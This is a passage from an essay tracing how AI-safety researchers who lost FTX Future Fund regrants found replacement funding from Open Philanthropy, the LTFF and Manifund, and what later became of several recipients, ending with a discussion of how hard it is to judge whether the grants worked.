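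Not everyone with a small grant made the same choice she did. A commenter on *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* had given away a whole grant, splitting it between GiveWell's fund for its top charities and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people.

A reply to Van Nostrand's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued for more leniency toward individuals than toward charities. Someone who works on a grant gives up the chance to sell that work elsewhere, so returning the pay would leave them worse off than if they had never taken the grant. A cancer charity that receives $500,000 from a fraudster and spends it on cancer research has given up much less, because it exists to fund research.

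This is convincing for a researcher who had finished the work. It is less convincing for somebody in Van Nostrand's position, whose project was over and who had money left that nobody had worked for. The question is harder for a researcher who was two months into a six-month grant in November 2022, had most of the money in the bank, and had turned down a job offer to take the grant. On Van Nostrand's view, the pay for the next four months was unearned, and spending it on more research would give FTX's executives what they wanted. But Van Nostrand's hardship exception would have to cover the time the researcher needed to find a new job.

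## Replacement funding and the researchers' later work

Researchers who lost FTX money had to look for another funder just as other funders were becoming more cautious. Within days of the first reports of trouble at FTX, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its long-term programs, which included AI risk. It expected to have many more projects to choose from, and its capital had fallen over the year. It made an exception for urgent requests that seemed very likely to meet its new standard. It thought small grants had the best chance, so a request for a few months' pay for one researcher could have qualified.

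### Emergency money

On November 16, 2022, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruist community building. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* sets out the terms. Grantees could apply even if they had several months of savings. Open Philanthropy would judge them by the same standard as other applicants, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and it warned that a sizable fraction of applications might fail. It did not expect to insure anyone against clawbacks.

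One commenter found that the form's instructions were to attach what applicants had already sent to the Future Fund and write nothing new. This was convenient for open-call grantees but less useful to regrant recipients, who may never have written a proposal because a regrantor had recommended them.

Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for the career transitions of individual FTX grantees, a total it last updated in March 2024. It did not name the grantees or say how many there were. The money would have supported about 30 people for three months each, at the LTFF's estimate of about $25,000 per person for that period. The total covers only career transitions, so it may leave out people who got money to continue the same research. Under the same call, Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 over three years, nearly half the career-transition total, for Tom Goldstein's research at the University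 of Maryland on how neural networks generalize.

Scott Alexander tried to match donors with projects that had lost funding, but wrote in *Open Thread 250* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he did not expect to fill more than a few percent of the funding gap. He directed people who could give over $250,000 to Open Philanthropy and smaller donors to the group Nonlinear. In *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*, Woods, Spartz and Spartz (2022) offered Future Fund grantees less than $10,000 each to tide them over, using their own money and other donors'. The application form took under ten minutes. At 2022 rates, $10,000 was two months' pay for Murphy and less than one month's for Kwa. Nonlinear later closed applications and sent people to Open Philanthropy and other funders. Its announcement does not state how much it paid out.

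Open Philanthropy's pause ended around the turn of the year. Its staff had ranked nearly all the grants they had made over 18 months, along with some by FTX's funders, and decided how far down the ranking they could afford to fund. According to Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, between 40% and 70% of its own past long-term grantmaking, by value, would still have qualified. The post gave no figure for the FTX grants. Former recipients could have used one to judge their chances much better, and it would have been the closest thing to an outside assessment of the Future Fund's choices.

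### The LTFF after the collapse

The LTFF was the obvious place for an individual to apply. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund had paid 327 grants worth $12.16M between January 2022 and April 2023. The average grant was about $37,200, almost the same as for the seven listed regrants, although the LTFF's figure includes some grants to organizations.

Bergal and colleagues do not name any of the seven. But nearly 70 of their roughly 260 public entries are anonymous, and another 52 grantees, whose grants total $1.41M, asked to be left out of the public report. Any of the seven could be in either group. Other people who lost FTX money are just as hard to find, because Bergal and colleagues never give that as the reason for a grant.

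The grant dates are also of little help. Most of the grants came before FTX failed. The public entries include only three decisions from December 2022, followed by 13 from January 2023 and 29 from March. If many displaced researchers turned to the LTFF, few seem to have received a decision before the new year.

Those who succeeded could get the same terms as before. In February 2023 the LTFF awarded Joseph Bloom $50,000 for six months of alignment research and Tamsin Leake $30,000 for six months, the same sums and periods as Xu's and Murphy's regrants. That month it also gave Carson Jones $10,000 to help alignment researchers improve through one-on-one conversations. He is probably the commenter who had asked in October whether people seeking money could approach the Future Fund's regrantors. In April the LTFF agreed to pay $100,000 to cover half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years,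 with MIRI paying the other half. Kosoy was the researcher to whom the Future Fund had promised a mathematician.

It had become harder to get a grant from the LTFF, though. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. Bergal and colleagues raised their standard at the end of 2022, and estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of their grants from earlier that year. By July 2023 they had $993,000 in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met the higher standard. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, so the two main alternatives to FTX were not really independent of each other.

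The collapse also made Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, reconsider how much to pay researchers. He had been offering them about 30% less than they would earn in industry. He was now undecided about whether the fund should pay much less than that, and accept losing some talented people, so that it could better survive a similar shock.

### Regranting in public

Manifund revived the Future Fund's model in 2023 with about $2M, $1.5M of it from one anonymous donor. It gave 14 regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. The donor chose the regrantors with the largest budgets, and Manifund's staff chose those with the smallest. As at the Future Fund, regrantors could choose grants on their own, and staff checked only that each grant was legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission.

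Manifund's main change was to publish everything, including the regrantor's name and written reasons. It told people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. Anyone could also post a project on the site for regrantors to consider. This gave researchers without connections a way to reach regrantors, which the Future Fund's program had lacked.

One of these public explanations concerns Rob Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. The regrantor Joel Becker thought it preposterous that someone with Long's expertise was unsure whether to ask for even a desk, a little engineering help and access to models. In October 2023 he gave Long $7,200 for five weeks of research, so that Long would not have to spend that time applying for jobs. No explanation this specific survives for any of the seven alignment regrants of 2022. Becker has taken part every year, so being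 named does not seem to have discouraged him.

Manifund raised $2.25M for its 2025 regranting round and announced ten regrantors with at least $100,000 each (Manifund, 2025). Thirteen regrantors eventually gave away about $2M. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from that round, averaging roughly $14,000, and 331 grants worth $5.1M since the program began. That $5.1M is about a sixth of what the Future Fund's regrantors had committed by mid-June 2022.

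Much of the 2025 money went to organizations. Forethought, which studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. But some grants closely resembled those from 2022. Becker gave $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering, or about $10,700 a month, nearly the same as Peng's rate.

Manifund was still raising money for the 2026 round when it published its plans. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) proposes 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each if it can raise $2M, and a larger program if it can raise $5M. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) lists more than 30 people, but proposes only $50,000 each if it raises $2M. Many had agreed, and Manifund was waiting to hear from others. The list includes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped run the Future Fund and has since been a regrantor for Manifund. Donors with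 at least $50,000 can also join and direct their own money. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?*, this makes it easier to fund independent researchers from the charitable accounts that many rich donors use, which mostly support only established charities.

### The end of the LTFF

In August 2026 the LTFF announced that it was closing, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35M since 2017. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do, and that many other funders had since entered the field. He also wrote that legally awkward grants, including those to individuals, took up disproportionate time, and that he had found himself limiting what he would consider to suit the charity that housed the fund.

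EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place, with a full-time team and about $1M to start. Individuals can apply at any time and need no introduction. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives a typical grant range of $10,000 to $150,000. Six months' pay at any of the 2022 rates would fit within this range. But the LTFF also made dozens of grants under $10,000, for expenses such as a course or a new computer, and it is less clear who will fund those now. EA Funds warned that replies would be slow for the first few months and declined to promise a response time. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists the new fund as open to donations, but Giving What We Can has not evaluated it.

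The new fund's priorities may matter more to individuals than its eligibility rules. EA Funds believes the field has plenty of ways to find and train people but too few organizations that can employ them. A person who wants funding for three months to try out alignment research is eligible, but the fund is more interested in people starting new research groups.

The LTFF's former managers will distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a joint application system for several large donors. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to trust. The first round should distribute $15M to $25M, and individuals can apply. The LTFF has already transferred almost all the pending applications for which it had the applicants' permission. An independent researcher in late 2026 therefore has more places to apply for funding than in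 December 2022, and at least one of them has far more money than the LTFF ever had in a single year.

### What became of the seven

The later careers of four recipients can be traced, though one identification is only probable. Kwa went on to work at METR, and Scher joined MIRI about two years after the summer his regrant covered. Murphy's forum profile lists independent alignment research after Google.

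The fourth is Aidan O'Gara, an undergraduate when he received $46,000 in 2022. One of Manifund's ten regrantors for 2025 was an Aidan O'Gara who makes grants at Longview, a philanthropic advisory group. He is very likely the same person, since the name is uncommon and the field is small, but neither Manifund nor the Future Fund links the two. Manifund usually avoids inviting professional grantmakers, but it made an exception for him because Longview rarely considers grants under $200,000, and a budget of his own would let him make small ones quickly. None of the 146 grants in Manifund's list for that round is in his name.

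The results of the regrants themselves are much harder to identify. Murphy's series on interpretability, seemingly the natural candidate, may have been the reason he was funded, since he had announced it by May 2022 and his regrant probably joined the public list only in September. Scher may have spent his funded summer mostly on training. Kwa may have been working for MIRI during his three months, in which case MIRI would share the credit for any results.

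The Future Fund's entries for David Xu and Andi Peng name only a field, so a later AI safety paper by either would not show what the regrant paid for unless it acknowledged the money. Xu's later work is also harder to identify because many researchers share his name. Kris Shrishak's entry is a little more useful because work on cryptography and AI safety would at least match the stated purpose.

### Why careers are weak evidence

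Kwa, Scher and probably O'Gara went on to work for organizations concerned with AI risk. This doesn't show that regranting worked, because regrantors were looking for people who already seemed promising. If four in five people like these would have stayed in the field without a regrant, there would be about a one in five chance that all seven would still be in it, even if the money had made no difference to any of them.

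Two funders supported Joseph Bloom and published their reasons, but it is still hard to divide the credit for his later work between them, or to tell whether either grant changed where he ended up. Manifund counts its $25,000 grant to him in July 2023 among its greatest successes, because he later released a widely used software library for interpretability and led work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. But the LTFF had funded him for the previous six months. Its evaluator, Thomas Larsen, had a reference placing Bloom among the top three participants in a training program, and expected that without a grant Bloom would look for money elsewhere and then try for a job at an AI safety organization. Larsen thought such jobs were generally more productive than independent research, but he doubted that Bloom would get one.

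Manifund argues that a few successes can prove a program's value because giving depends on rare hits. Its main example is Timaeus, a research organization that received $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors in 2023 and later merged into a group that won a $160M grant. Manifund treats the early money like an investor's stake and values it at $7.6M, more than its entire regranting budget to date. Timaeus is a fair counterexample to the claim that small grants never lead to anything, but $7.6M is much too generous as a measure of what the grants achieved. That figure depends on assuming that a large later grant measures the good Timaeus did and that the first funders deserve credit for a fixed share of that good.

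The 2022 regrants are even harder to judge this way because most of the recipients are unknown. The seven received only a small part of the roughly 60 AI regrants, and their careers don't show how many of the other recipients stayed in the field. People who tried alignment research and gave it up are also less likely to have a staff profile that mentions it.

A fair test would follow people who nearly got money as well as people who did. The LTFF scored its applicants, so its managers could compare those just above the funding cutoff with those just below it, perhaps starting with the grants they put on hold in 2023. The Future Fund randomized some of its choices of regrantor, but not of recipient. A similar comparison would be possible only if its staff had kept a record of the people whom regrantors considered and passed over, many of whom would never have known they were being considered.
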